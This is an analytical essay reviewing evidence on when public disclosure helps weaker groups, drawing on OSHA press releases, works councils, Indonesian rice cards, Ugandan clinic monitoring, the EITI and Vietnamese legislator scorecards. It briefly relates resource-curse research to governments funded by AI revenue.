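Pay transparency laws don't show clearly how much leverage matters, because they often change workers' bargaining power as well as what they know. Workplace safety allows a better comparison, because the same kind of publicity reached workplaces with strong unions and those with weak ones.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules but can inspect very few of the workplaces it covers. In May 2009, it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not tell the public about the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but people nearby were more likely to read about the first. Johnson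 (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to study how publicity about one workplace affected others.

He looked at what inspectors later found at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers. Regional offices did not always follow the rule, so crossing the cutoff only made a press release more likely. The calculation in Johnson's 2017 working version of *Regulation by Shaming* corrects for this. Crossing the cutoff raised the probability of a release by 0.26, and neighboring workplaces had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections. The estimated effect of an actual release is therefore:

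0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

A press release reduced violations at neighboring workplaces by about 73 percent, from an average of 2.36 at workplaces near a site whose penalty fell just below the cutoff for a press release. By comparison, OSHA inspections reduce later violations at the inspected site by 28 to 48 percent.

Several checks suggest that the publicity caused the improvement. Two regions had used the $40,000 cutoff for years before 2009, and the effect appeared only there then. Johnson found no improvement among nearby workplaces in other sectors. Inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital also became less common, so employers seem to have reduced real dangers as well as technical breaches.

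Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His working version estimated at least 40, but it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometers. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* report improvements up to 50 kilometers away, which probably explains much of the difference.

Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubts in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that a press release has a long-term effect. The effects that Johnson measured were still present in the third year after a penalty, which partly answers this objection. Foulke also points out that a company with many lesser violations can escape publicity if its penalty is small, which is a fair criticism of the cutoff.

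Employers may have improved because they feared OSHA, because they feared their workers, or because the news reminded them about safety. They reduced other violations at least as much as the ones described in the press releases, which suggests that managers weren't using the releases to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing most strictly. Workplaces that were the subject of a release also seem to have improved more than workplaces with nearly the same fine and no release, although this sample was small. Managers at the publicized workplaces already knew how OSHA enforced its rules, so the publicity must have worried them for some other reason.

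Johnson then compared areas with strong and weak unions. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighboring workplaces where unionization was above the median, and to no significant change where it was below. He also compared states with and without right-to-work laws, which tend to weaken unions by letting workers benefit from a union contract without paying dues. A press release led to about 3.8 fewer violations in states without these laws and had almost no effect in states with them.

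The improvement in strongly unionized areas did not depend on whether a workplace had its own union. A non-union employer may improve conditions because it fears that a scandal would help a union recruit its staff. Workers might also resign or demand higher pay for dangerous work, and they can probably do so more effectively where unions are strong. Fung and colleagues similarly found that chemical hazard information made a documented difference only in unionized workplaces.

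The evidence that employers feared their workers is good but indirect. Johnson did not observe strikes, resignations or pay demands after the press releases. States with right-to-work laws also tend to have other policies that favor employers. They are mostly the same places where few workers belong to unions, so the comparisons by law and by union membership are not really independent. The slides report larger effects where local newspapers were robust, which might also explain part of the difference. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study for general readers, states that companies made changes only when they faced the threat of union action. This slightly overstates the finding, because an estimate near zero does not rule out small improvements where that threat was absent.

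Even so, the difference between areas is large. It would be hard to explain if information alone made employers behave better, because the press releases contained the same sort of facts everywhere.

### Works councils

In much of Europe, workers can get information from their employer through a works council, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. German employees can elect one in any private workplace with at least five regular staff. The employer has to tell the council about its staffing plans and about new technology that will affect how people work, and hear the council's views before each dismissal. The employer needs the council's agreement on some subjects, including working hours and devices that monitor staff, and a conciliation board decides if they disagree. The council can't call a strike, and unions negotiate most basic pay separately.

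Information can help both workers and employers. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Theory of Works Councils*, consider an employer that asks for longer hours because business is bad. Workers know that a prosperous employer might make the same claim, so they may refuse even when it is true, and the firm could then close. A works council that has seen the accounts can tell them whether to believe it. Freeman and Lazear also argue that a council with more power will claim a larger share of the profits for workers. An employer may therefore resist giving a council much power, even if doing so would benefit the business as a whole.

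German workplaces with works councils tend to pay more, and fewer of their workers quit. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the councils, because these workplaces are also larger on average and more likely to have a union contract. Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of information, consultation and the power to block decisions, so it could not show what a council would achieve with information alone.

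Finland comes closer to such a test. Since 1991, workers at Finnish firms with at least 150 employees have had a right to representation on the board or on an advisory council, mainly to improve communication with management. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) found that this right slightly raised productivity and helped firms survive. It did not change how often workers quit, and at most slightly improved their wages, job security and health. Interviews and surveys suggested that the system helped people share information but did little to increase workers' power.

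In Austria, a 2011 law required larger firms to report men's and women's pay to the works council, or directly to staff where there was no council. The reports were confidential, so workers could not publicize them. Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023), in *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, found no discernible effect on the pay of either sex. Austrian collective agreements already set minimum pay for most jobs, which may have left a smaller gap for the reports to correct. Still, the result shows that giving a works council information is not enough if the council gains no new power to act on it.

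German works councils' influence over employers probably comes mostly from their right to delay or block decisions, but they need information to use that right well. For example, a council that can veto software for monitoring staff has to know what the software does. Since 2021, German law has made it easier for councils to bring in an outside expert when they assess an AI system.

The European Union has since tried to combine several of these approaches. Its pay transparency rules were due to apply from June 2026, five years after Colorado's law. Bloomberg's *How Colorado’s Salary Laws Sparked a Global Push for Open Pay* (2026) credits the Colorado law with starting an international trend. Under the EU rules, employers have to tell applicants the starting pay or range. Larger employers also have to review pay jointly with workers' representatives if they report a gender pay gap of at least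 5 percent in any category of workers and neither justify nor correct it within six months. It is too early to know whether the joint reviews will raise women's pay or mainly hold back men's.

Information strengthened workers when they could take it to another employer, or when strong unions meant their reaction could harm their own employer. Publishing coworkers' pay made wages more equal but often weakened workers who bargained alone, and giving workers' representatives information without new powers changed little. The gains from salary ranges may be the easiest to lose, because they depend on other employers wanting to hire. A young programmer who finds a third fewer vacancies than last year can know what each job pays and still be unable to get another one.

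## Do poor citizens get better treatment when officials' conduct is made public?

A village official who hands out government rice may not need the villagers' work or spending, as an employer or a supermarket would. Poor citizens can still have other kinds of leverage over such officials. They may have a legal right to a benefit, or be able to vote the official out or complain to someone above him. Since the early 2000s, researchers have run many field experiments to test whether information helps people use this leverage. Some found large benefits and others found none.

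### Rice cards in Indonesia

In 2012, Indonesia's largest permanent aid program for poor households was Raskin, which entitled 17.5 million of them to buy 15 kilograms of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. Village officials collected the rice and sold it to residents, with little supervision from the central government. Eligible households typically got about 5 kilograms and paid over 40 percent more than the official price, so they received only about a third of the subsidy. Some of the missing rice went to neighbors who were not on the official list, and some disappeared. Only 30 percent of eligible households knew they were on the list.

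According to J-PAL's *Empowering Citizens with Information*, the government was considering sending these households identification cards and asked for evidence first. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) reports the resulting experiment in 572 villages. In 378 randomly chosen villages, the government mailed cards telling households that they were eligible and could buy 15 kilograms a month; it sent none to the other 194. Officials in every village got the same list and the same rules, so the cards changed what residents knew but not what officials knew.

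In the villages with cards, eligible households received 26 percent more subsidy. The gain was still substantial after 18 months, and by then it was worth more than seven times what the cards had cost. This average includes many households that never got a card, because village heads often controlled the delivery. In several villages, the project's staff found the cards in a drawer in the head's office. Ineligible households received no less than before, so the extra rice must have come from rice that used to go missing. Those losses fell by 33 to 58 percent. Eligible households still got only about 41 percent of the subsidy they were due, up from 32 percent.

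The government also tested two additions. It printed the official price on half of the cards. In half of the card villages, staff put up posters of the eligibility list in each neighborhood and played an announcement over the mosque loudspeaker. *The Power of Transparency*, an earlier version of the study by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, reported that printing the price raised the subsidy by 21 percent compared with cards without it, and that the public announcements raised it by 16 percent compared with cards alone. The published estimates imply smaller gains of about 11 and 14 percent. The effect of the printed price is only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance.

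### Why did officials give up the rice?

Banerjee and colleagues think the cards helped households bargain. In their model, a village head offers each household part of its entitlement, and the household can accept or complain to an outside authority. Complaining takes time and trouble. A household that believes it is due only 5 kilograms will accept 5, but one that knows it is due 15 expects more from complaining, so the head has to offer more to keep it quiet. He doesn't know exactly what each household believes, so he will sometimes offer too little and provoke a complaint, which reduces his chance of being re-elected.

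In the model, information does not necessarily help. If complaints make the head likely to lose the next election anyway, he has less reason to behave well and may steal more while he can.

Several findings support the bargaining explanation. Village leaders reported protests about 18 percent of the time in card villages and 11 percent in other villages. Printing the price mainly led officials to hand over more rice, not to charge the correct price. Officials who feared an inspection would probably have corrected the price, since the government had chosen to print that rule. The gains also lasted, although the central government did not start checking more closely. After the cards went national, a village head elsewhere in Indonesia told the researchers that he had asked residents at his annual meeting to approve his plan for sharing out the rice. Eligible households now knew what they were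 due and refused, so he had to give each of them the full 15 kilograms.

The public announcements probably made it easier for residents to act together. A village head can retaliate more easily against one person who complains than against fifty. In villages with posters and loudspeakers, residents were more likely to think that others had seen the list too. The announcements also got more cards delivered, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, since receiving a card appears to have been worth more in these villages than in the others.

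The households' leverage came from a specific right, which the national government had created and paid for, and from having enough people to cause trouble at a meeting, rather than from their labor or spending. About 70 percent of the villages also elected their heads. An earlier survey had found that only 59 percent of Indonesian village heads who ran again were re-elected, so a head had reason to worry about complaints. The experiment does not show how much each source contributed.

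The study does show that leverage alone was not enough. In half of the card villages, the government mailed cards only to the poorest households, about a third of those eligible. The other eligible households had the same right to the rice, had the same vote, and were on the village head's list, but the researchers detected no benefit to them. Like the Colorado workers who saw other employers' salary ranges, the households with cards seem to have learned about leverage they already had.

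*The impact of open government* (Williamson and Eisen, 2016) describes an experiment in New Delhi in which very poor residents applied for ration cards. Some of them also filed a request under India's right to information law, asking about the status of their application and how long applications usually took. Those who did got their cards almost as fast as applicants who paid a bribe. The experimenters thought a request showed the official that the applicant had "some leverage over the bureaucracy." The law lets information commissions fine officials who ignore requests, which gives an official a personal reason to deal with the file.

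But people who know about a right may still be unable to use it. India guarantees rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year on public projects. Researchers led by Martin Ravallion showed a 25-minute film about this guarantee in 40 Indian villages, chosen at random from 150. Banerjee and colleagues note that residents learned more about their rights, but the program's results did not change. The difference may be that the Indonesian rice had already been allocated to the village, whereas a local official can't easily employ people on a project that nobody has approved or funded.

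### Health clinics in Uganda

Patients usually have a less definite claim than households due 15 kilograms of rice. Uganda's government clinics are supposed to treat people for free, but a patient can't easily prove that a nurse was careless or came to work late. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2007) describes the best-known experiment on this problem, which covered 50 Ugandan communities. In half of them, residents received a report card that compared their clinic with others and with national standards. They then met to discuss the clinic's problems and plan what to do about them.

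A year later, deaths of children under five were 33 percent lower in these communities than in the others (Kosack and Fung 2014, *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*). Use of outpatient services was 20 percent higher, health workers missed fewer days, and residents were doing more to monitor them. The project cost about $3 per household and provided no extra staff or medicine. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, found that the improvements lasted with little further help. They also tested a cheaper version that encouraged residents to take part but gave them no information about staff performance. It had no effect on care or health, which suggests that the information was essential.

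A larger experiment modeled closely on the original was much less successful. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson's *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (2026) covered 187 Ugandan health centers and 7,288 nearby households. Each community in the program got a report card on its health center and held a meeting, which about 100 people attended on average. Health workers met separately, and then the two sides met to agree on what each would do. Organizers returned every six months to check on progress.

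After 20 months, care and patient satisfaction had each improved slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers conventionally regard a fifth as a weak effect. People did not use the health centers more, their children's health did not improve, and no fewer children died. Residents did not monitor or penalize health workers more than before, so Raffler and colleagues conclude that the staff responded to the program itself and not to pressure from patients. Some workers may have felt watched, or been troubled to learn that their center was worse than others nearby. New York's heart surgeons may have improved for similar reasons.

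One possible reason the two experiments produced such different results is that the first result was partly luck. The first experiment tested the program at only 25 clinics, and *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, a later review of the larger experiment, describes the first as statistically underpowered. When a small experiment finds a large effect, the true effect is often smaller.

Another possibility is that Ugandan health care had improved in the intervening decade, leaving fewer deaths that a more diligent nurse could prevent. In the larger experiment, the program did reduce child deaths in the least developed areas with the highest initial death rates. Raffler and colleagues also find that similar programs in several countries tended to work better where people were less healthy to begin with. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a subgroup and a handful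 of studies.

The larger experiment may also have missed some kinds of pressure from citizens. Its measure of citizen monitoring combined attendance at village meetings, whether people discussed the health center there, and whether they thought the community would find out about a lazy or absent health worker. Nearly 90 percent of households already attended meetings, so that part of the measure had little room to rise. But a flaw in this measure would not explain why child deaths stayed the same.

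Patients had little leverage. More than half of the households with a health problem had used something other than a government health center, but the centers treated people for free, so they probably lost little when patients went elsewhere. Local councilors were supposed to help oversee the centers, but at the lower level winners led by an average of 52 percentage points, so few councilors had to worry about angry patients. Health workers also could not do much about low pay or missing medicines.

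This lack of leverage fits the disappointing result, but it can't explain why the two experiments had different results. Uganda has had the same president since 1986, and nothing suggests that patients had more power in 2004 than a decade later. If the first result was accurate, disclosure can sometimes save lives even where patients have very little leverage.

Similar programs in other countries have had mixed results. In two, fewer children died. The Transparency for Development project, whose researchers included Kosack and Fung, tried to improve care for mothers and newborns in Indonesia and Tanzania. Facilitators gave residents information about local problems, and residents devised their own plans to fix them. Most communities carried out at least some of their plans, but Arkedis and colleagues (2021) found no effect on health in either country.

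### Auditors, voters and newspapers

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken compared pressure from residents with pressure from the government in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what each should have cost, and Olken compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. Villages normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Telling them in advance that auditors would definitely come reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points.

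In other villages, Olken's team invited hundreds of residents to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. More people came and discussed problems, but the average amount missing hardly changed. Officials stole less of the money meant for wages but about as much of the money meant for materials. Laborers know whether they were paid and lose their own money if they weren't, whereas few villagers can tell whether a road contains enough gravel, and none of them is personally owed any.

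The audits were more effective because they threatened officials with a sanction. But auditors also made their findings public at a village meeting, so officials may have feared their neighbors as well as the government. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

Voters can also punish officials, but information often fails to change how they vote. Metaketa I was a set of coordinated experiments that told voters about their politicians' performance shortly before an election. Researchers planned seven experiments and completed six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) combines the results and reports that, on average, neither good nor bad news noticeably changed support for the incumbent. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, so this is stronger evidence than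 a collection of separate studies, which might leave out unpublished results.

The failure may have happened because voters didn't trust the information, didn't think it relevant, or cared more about a politician's party. Voters may also not know whom to blame when several levels of government share responsibility for a service. And someone who gets a leaflet a few weeks before an election can't tell from it whether anyone else has read it.

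Newspaper readers know that many others see the same stories all year round. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess examined how 16 Indian states responded to crop failures and floods between 1958 and 1992. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1 percent more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3 percent more. Governments also tended to respond more where turnout was higher or elections were closer.

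Besley and Burgess argue that this happens because politicians have more to gain from helping vulnerable people when voters can find out who helped. After a flood, people who need relief want to know whether their state government sent any, and they are numerous enough to affect an election. News about relief seems more likely to change votes than a leaflet about a legislator's record, because the benefit is large and it's clear who is responsible. But Besley and Burgess did not assign newspapers at random. States with more newspapers may also have had better organized citizens or more capable officials, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments.

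A recent experiment in India, Prabhakar's *Transparency without reach?*, examined what people do between elections. Half of 2,107 villagers in the Ranchi district watched a video showing that their district performed worse than its neighbors on child malnutrition, schools and roads. The video also explained how to complain. It raised the share of villagers who signed a petition to the district's chief official by 5 percentage points, and the share who attended a workshop on complaints by 8 points. The increase came from people who had thought their district was doing better than it was. Before the video, 90 percent of villagers believed that citizens had little influence, and the video did not change their minds. The experiment shows that information can lead more people to speak up, but Prabhakar does not report whether officials acted on the petitions.

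### When stronger groups are watching

Publicity could also hurt a weak group by alerting people who oppose helping it. For example, a mayor who wants to extend water pipes to an unauthorized settlement might meet no objections if she does it quietly. But if she has to publish the plan, homeowners who vote in large numbers may demand that she spend the money on their own streets.

Coleman and Severson (2015) argue in *Transparency and Good Governance in the Lab* that even an official with strong reasons to help a disadvantaged group will give it less when people with the power to block the decision are watching. Their abstract describes a laboratory experiment to test this idea but doesn't give the results, and the paper does not appear to have been published in a journal.

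*Transparency, Class Bias, and Redistribution* (Severson, 2018) analyzed US states over time and found that they made less effort to provide welfare where both budget openness and class bias in voting increased. Class bias is the degree to which richer people vote more than poorer people. The finding is consistent with the argument that open budgets let richer voters notice welfare spending and object to it, but the evidence is indirect. Trends across states can't show whether richer voters reacted this way, and something else may have changed in the same states.

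Other research suggests that the danger is real but doesn't measure its size. People who take part in public meetings tend to be richer, better educated and better connected than those who don't, so Williamson and Eisen warn that opening up government can help people who already have power. *Too Much Sunshine*, a study of open meetings laws in US state legislatures, notes that the case against publicity in negotiations rests mostly on theory, surveys and laboratory experiments. Few researchers have observed actual negotiations.

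The evidence from Indonesia is mixed. In 2008, over 2,000 village officials refused to take part in a new cash program because of protests about errors in its list of recipients. Many of the protesters may have been poor themselves, but the episode shows that people left out of a program can endanger it for others. In the rice experiment, complaints from people who received no rice also became more common, but eligible households gained most in the villages that publicized the list.

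The likely reason is that their extra rice would otherwise have been stolen, so their neighbors lost nothing. Publicity is more likely to backfire when a stronger group would have to pay for the weaker group's gain, as the homeowners would in the water pipe example. But secrecy would not reliably protect the weaker group, because it also helps officials hide that they are keeping the benefit for themselves.

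### What did the successful cases have in common?

The table sorts these studies by three kinds of leverage. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, Indonesian households could complain to officials above the village head, but those officials rarely checked what happened to the rice.

| Study | Specific right to claim? | Vote that mattered? | Official who could enforce? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
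| Rice cards, Indonesia | Yes | In most villages | Yes, but with little supervision | Subsidy up 26% |
| Information requests, New Delhi | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Ration cards almost as fast as with a bribe |
| Film on guaranteed work, India | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | More knowledge, same program results |
| Road audits, Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes | Missing spending down 8 points |
| Road meetings, Indonesia | Only to wages | Yes | Rarely | Little average change |
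| Newspapers and relief, Indian states | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | More relief where circulation was higher |
| First clinic experiment, Uganda | Only to free care | Barely | Barely | Child deaths down 33% |
| Larger clinic experiment, Uganda | Only to free care | Barely | Barely | Slightly better care, no fewer child deaths |
| Transparency for Development | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No effect on health |
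| Metaketa I | No | Yes, but few changed theirs | No | No average effect on votes |

Information usually helped when people could use it to claim something specific or when an official could enforce the rules. General information about poor performance helped less reliably, even when people could vote. A specific claim probably helps because each household can check whether it got its 15 kilograms and can complain without persuading others to join in. An official who can enforce the rules helps because residents don't have to impose penalties themselves.

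But this pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from sorting the studies after their results were known. Anyone who knows which of ten studies succeeded can probably find something the successes share. The table also has clear exceptions. The two Ugandan experiments have the same entries but very different results, and the Indian film told people about a definite right without improving what they got.

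Kosack and Fung reviewed 16 experiments and argue that disclosure is more likely to improve services when people do not have to organize, politicians do not resist, and few officials stand between the decision and the service. The results largely fit this explanation, but Kosack and Fung published the two together, so the fit is not an independent test. They applied what they had learned to new cases in Transparency for Development, which failed in both countries where it was tried.

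A better test would predict which communities have enough leverage to succeed, then give every community the same information. The rice experiment came close by varying who got a card, but it did not vary people's rights or votes. In that experiment and in the road audits, the national government also wanted local officials to obey its rules. It created the right to cheap rice, mailed the cards, and sent the auditors. Poor citizens could use information against a village head partly because the more powerful national government was, at least officially, on their side.

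## Does transparency work where rulers do not depend on the public?

A national government that needs little from its people has less reason than Indonesia's did to side with them against local officials. The closest existing examples are states that get most of their revenue from oil or minerals. Such a government can sell crude oil abroad, or tax the few companies that pump it, and use the money to pay its police without needing millions of skilled and cooperative taxpayers. If AI came to supply most of a government's revenue, as predicted in the gradual disempowerment argument, that government might be in a similar position.

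### Oil money and AI money

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of taxes on its citizens. One example from before the oil era is nineteenth-century Peru, whose government sold guano, the seabird droppings that farmers used as fertilizer. The sociologist Miguel Centeno, quoted in *Following up with some resource curse literature*, argues that this income held back the development of the Peruvian state.

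The "resource curse" is the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. The economist Paul Krugman describes it as familiar but controversial. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies it to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think that a government looks after people largely because it needs them. A government funded by oil needs only enough trained people to get the oil to a port.

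Drago and Laine expect a government funded by AI companies to have even less reason to invest in its people. They add that competition between countries could discourage generosity, because a country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind one that didn't.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drago and Laine would worry more as the corporate tax share in rich countries rose toward these levels.

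Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources, but Norway is one of the richest countries in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The source of a government's money isn't enough to predict how it will treat its citizens.

Results can also vary widely between autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in both countries one man had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept most of the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

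The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. In their account, rulers with oil prefer to keep the money but will pay for clinics and schools if they fear the population might otherwise overthrow them. People whose taxes the ruler doesn't need can therefore still have leverage through disruption.

### Publishing what oil and mining companies pay

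The best-known attempt to use disclosure in resource-rich countries is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). British prime minister Tony Blair announced it in 2002, and it began in London the following year, according to UK EITI's *What is EITI?*. Governments, companies and campaigners agreed on its founding principles, which are still part of its rules (EITI, 2023). By June 2024, 56 countries were taking part (UK EITI, *EITI Standard explainer*, 2024).

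The basic method is to compare two sets of accounts. Oil, gas and mining companies publish what they have paid to the government, government agencies publish what they have received, and an independent administrator matches the figures. If a mining company reports paying $50 million in royalties and the ministry reports receiving $42 million, someone has to explain the $8 million difference. A group of representatives from government, industry and civil society oversees the process in each country. In Germany, the administrator wins the contract through a public tender, according to D-EITI's *What is the EITI?*.

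In Nigeria, EITI reports revealed nearly $10 billion in missing tax and royalty payments, according to research cited in Fenton Villar's *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*.

For many years, the rules of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) covered little beyond the money going into the treasury. A minister could account for every dollar his government received and still spend it on his own family. Since 2016, the EITI has broadened its rules, including to cover how governments distribute the revenue and who ultimately owns the companies. It now also expects governments and companies to publish the data routinely on their own websites, according to its requirements.

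Citizens often have trouble using the information. Fenton Villar describes critics' complaints that governments can choose the members of the oversight group, including those meant to represent civil society, and that some of these representatives were invited too late to influence the agenda. Critics also complain that the reports can be too technical for most readers and that governments have ignored auditors' recommendations even after serious irregularities came to light.

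A government can evidently make progress on disclosing mining revenue while its citizens lose political power. In November 2023, after military takeovers in Burkina Faso, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) rated the country's performance as moderate, with 75.5 points, and credited it with publishing detailed information on large-scale mining. The EITI can expel a country that breaks its rules, but it can't give citizens the power to remove their government.

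Governments may join the EITI mainly to please foreign donors and investors. *The Transparency Paradox* argues that corrupt governments sign up because they care about their reputation with international donors and expect more aid in return. *Has the EITI been successful?* (Lujala, Rustad and Le Billon 2017), a review of 50 evaluations, reports relatively strong evidence that foreign investment rises after a country joins, and some evidence that aid does too. These governments want aid and investment, so the leverage of donors and investors could explain why they publish the figures at all.

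### Did the EITI reduce corruption?

Lujala and colleagues conclude that the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) has made transparency an international norm and gotten its members to publish reports on time. They find little systematic evidence that it has promoted public debate or improved living standards. Some studies suggest that it reduced corruption in particular countries, perhaps those with strong civil societies, but there is little evidence that it did so generally. Lujala and colleagues also note that the public may already know about mismanagement but be unable to object safely.

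The EITI's effect is difficult to measure because countries choose whether to join. A new president who promises to clean up mining might dismiss several crooked officials and join the EITI in the same year. If corruption then fell, the dismissals could be the cause, and a simple comparison of members with non-members could overstate the EITI's effect. The comparison could also understate it if unusually corrupt governments join to attract aid, because members would then look worse than non-members even if the scheme were helping.

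Earlier studies reached mixed results. Fenton Villar describes one that compared changes in corruption scores between 2002 and 2014 and found no significant difference between EITI members and non-members. It included countries that had joined recently, so it may have missed benefits that take time to appear. Studies of single countries compared each member with a composite of non-members. They found that perceived corruption fell in Zambia and marginally in Trinidad and Tobago after these countries committed to the EITI, but not in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras or Peru.

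Fenton Villar then tried to deal with the selection problem across 78 developing countries, 33 of which had committed to the EITI. He measured the change in perceived corruption between 2002, just before the scheme began, and 2016. The members improved by only 0.025 standard deviations more than the non-members as a whole, which was not statistically significant.

But the members differed from the other countries at the start, including in income, dependence on aid and perceived corruption. Fenton Villar therefore gave more weight to non-members that resembled the members in 2002. For example, a poor mining country that relied on aid would count for more than a richer country with no mines. After this adjustment, perceived corruption fell by 0.35 standard deviations more among members than among the comparison countries. With a difference of this size, about 64 percent of members would do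 better than the average comparison country, compared with 50 percent if membership made no difference.

Data from before the EITI existed support Fenton Villar's reweighting of the non-members. Between 1997 and 2002, future members' corruption scores were already changing differently from those of non-members as a whole, so the unadjusted comparison was unreliable. After the reweighting, the difference was no longer significant.

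This is the best of the evaluations described here, but its result is less solid than it looks. The adjustment can't account for factors missing from the data, such as a reforming president. Results from other corruption indexes were mostly similar but less consistent. All of these indexes measure perceptions of corruption across the whole public sector, not theft of oil or mining revenue. An expert might rate a country as cleaner just because it has joined an anti-corruption scheme. A modest improvement is plausible, but the study does not show that citizens caused it.

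The evaluations also provide little evidence about the rulers who depend least on outsiders. In 2017, the resource-dependent countries outside the EITI included Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Equatorial Guinea. Early members were mostly poor African countries that relied on aid. Because the scheme is voluntary, it is least likely to reach governments with plenty of oil money and no need for donors, which can decline to publish their accounts.

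### Vietnamese delegates under observation

An experiment in Vietnam avoided self-selection by choosing at random which politicians to expose. Vietnam is not a typical oil state, but its Communist Party controls who can run for the National Assembly, so delegates' careers depend more on party officials than on voters.

For *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Malesky, Schuler and Tran worked with VietnamNet, Vietnam's leading online newspaper. They randomly selected 144 delegates from a list of 462 members of the National Assembly and gave each a page on the newspaper's website. The pages went up in the first months of 2010 with photographs and biographical details. When the assembly met in May, VietnamNet added transcripts and a scorecard that it updated daily. Readers could see how often each delegate had spoken, how many of their questions were critical of government policy, and how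 they compared with other delegates. The pages received 1.3 million views in their first four months.

The researchers focused mainly on query sessions, in which delegates question ministers directly. About 70 percent of delegates normally say nothing in these sessions. The party tolerates some criticism there because it learns about problems in the provinces that might otherwise cause unrest. Malesky and colleagues reasoned that party leaders would be less tolerant if the public could easily see delegates embarrassing ministers, so publicity might make delegates more cautious.

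On average, transparency made no detectable difference. The selected delegates asked about as many questions as the others, and about the same share were critical. But results varied by province. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight internet subscriptions per 100 people, the estimates imply that a selected delegate asked one fewer question and the share of critical questions was about 12 percentage points lower. In debates on draft laws, which rarely embarrass anyone, selected delegates in better-connected provinces spoke slightly more. This suggests that they wanted to appear active without causing trouble.

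Publicity also seems to have harmed delegates' careers. In the 2011 election, the selected delegates were 9.5 percentage points less likely than other delegates to be renominated, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Voters do not appear to have been responsible, since turnout, spoiled ballots and confidence in the assembly were no different in the selected delegates' districts. Among those who ran again, officials tended to put selected delegates who had asked more questions in districts that were harder to win, while other delegates who asked questions got slightly easier districts.

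The average result is the most reliable because it compares groups chosen at random. The researchers did not assign internet access at random, and provinces with more subscriptions differ from others in many ways. Malesky and colleagues call the internet findings more speculative, and they urge caution about the electoral results because delegates chose whether to keep asking questions. The experiment drew a reply from the World Bank, Anderson's *Sunshine works*, and the experiment's main result does allow a milder conclusion than the original paper's title suggests. On average, publicity made delegates neither less active nor more active.

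If the more speculative findings are right, the publicity did lead to sanctions, but they came from party officials, who punished delegates for criticizing the government.

### Indignation or resignation

Research across many countries suggests that a lack of elections is only part of the problem. In *Transparency Is Not Enough* (2010), Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin found that releasing information does little to reduce corruption where education, newspaper circulation and free elections are weak. These conditions correspond to steps in the disclosure cycle that Fung and colleagues described. The two researchers also found that information released by governments had less effect than scrutiny from sources outside government control, such as a free press.

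Countries with free elections and good schools differ from others in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that these conditions make transparency work. But it fits the evidence from Vietnam, where few voters seem to have responded to the scorecards.

Information can also discourage people from acting. *Indignation or Resignation* (Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes, 2014) examined political interest, political involvement and trust in institutions across countries. In very corrupt countries, greater transparency tended to go with resignation rather than indignation. Bauhr and Grimes explain this as a collective action problem. A driver who would report one police officer for taking bribes may decide that reporting is pointless, and carry cash for bribes, after learning that the whole force takes them.

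Even in countries with weak institutions, citizens can react to information about corruption instead of resigning themselves to it. *To know is to act?* (Schnell, 2023), a review of research from several disciplines, found that they do, especially when many people share the information, when they already care about the issue and when they expect some punishment to follow. Prabhakar's experiment in India suggests the same.

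Expecting punishment is probably the most important of these conditions for a group that is losing leverage. If a disclosure reveals widespread wrongdoing but no way to stop it, people could conclude, perhaps correctly in some cases, that they are powerless.

### When economic figures lead to protest

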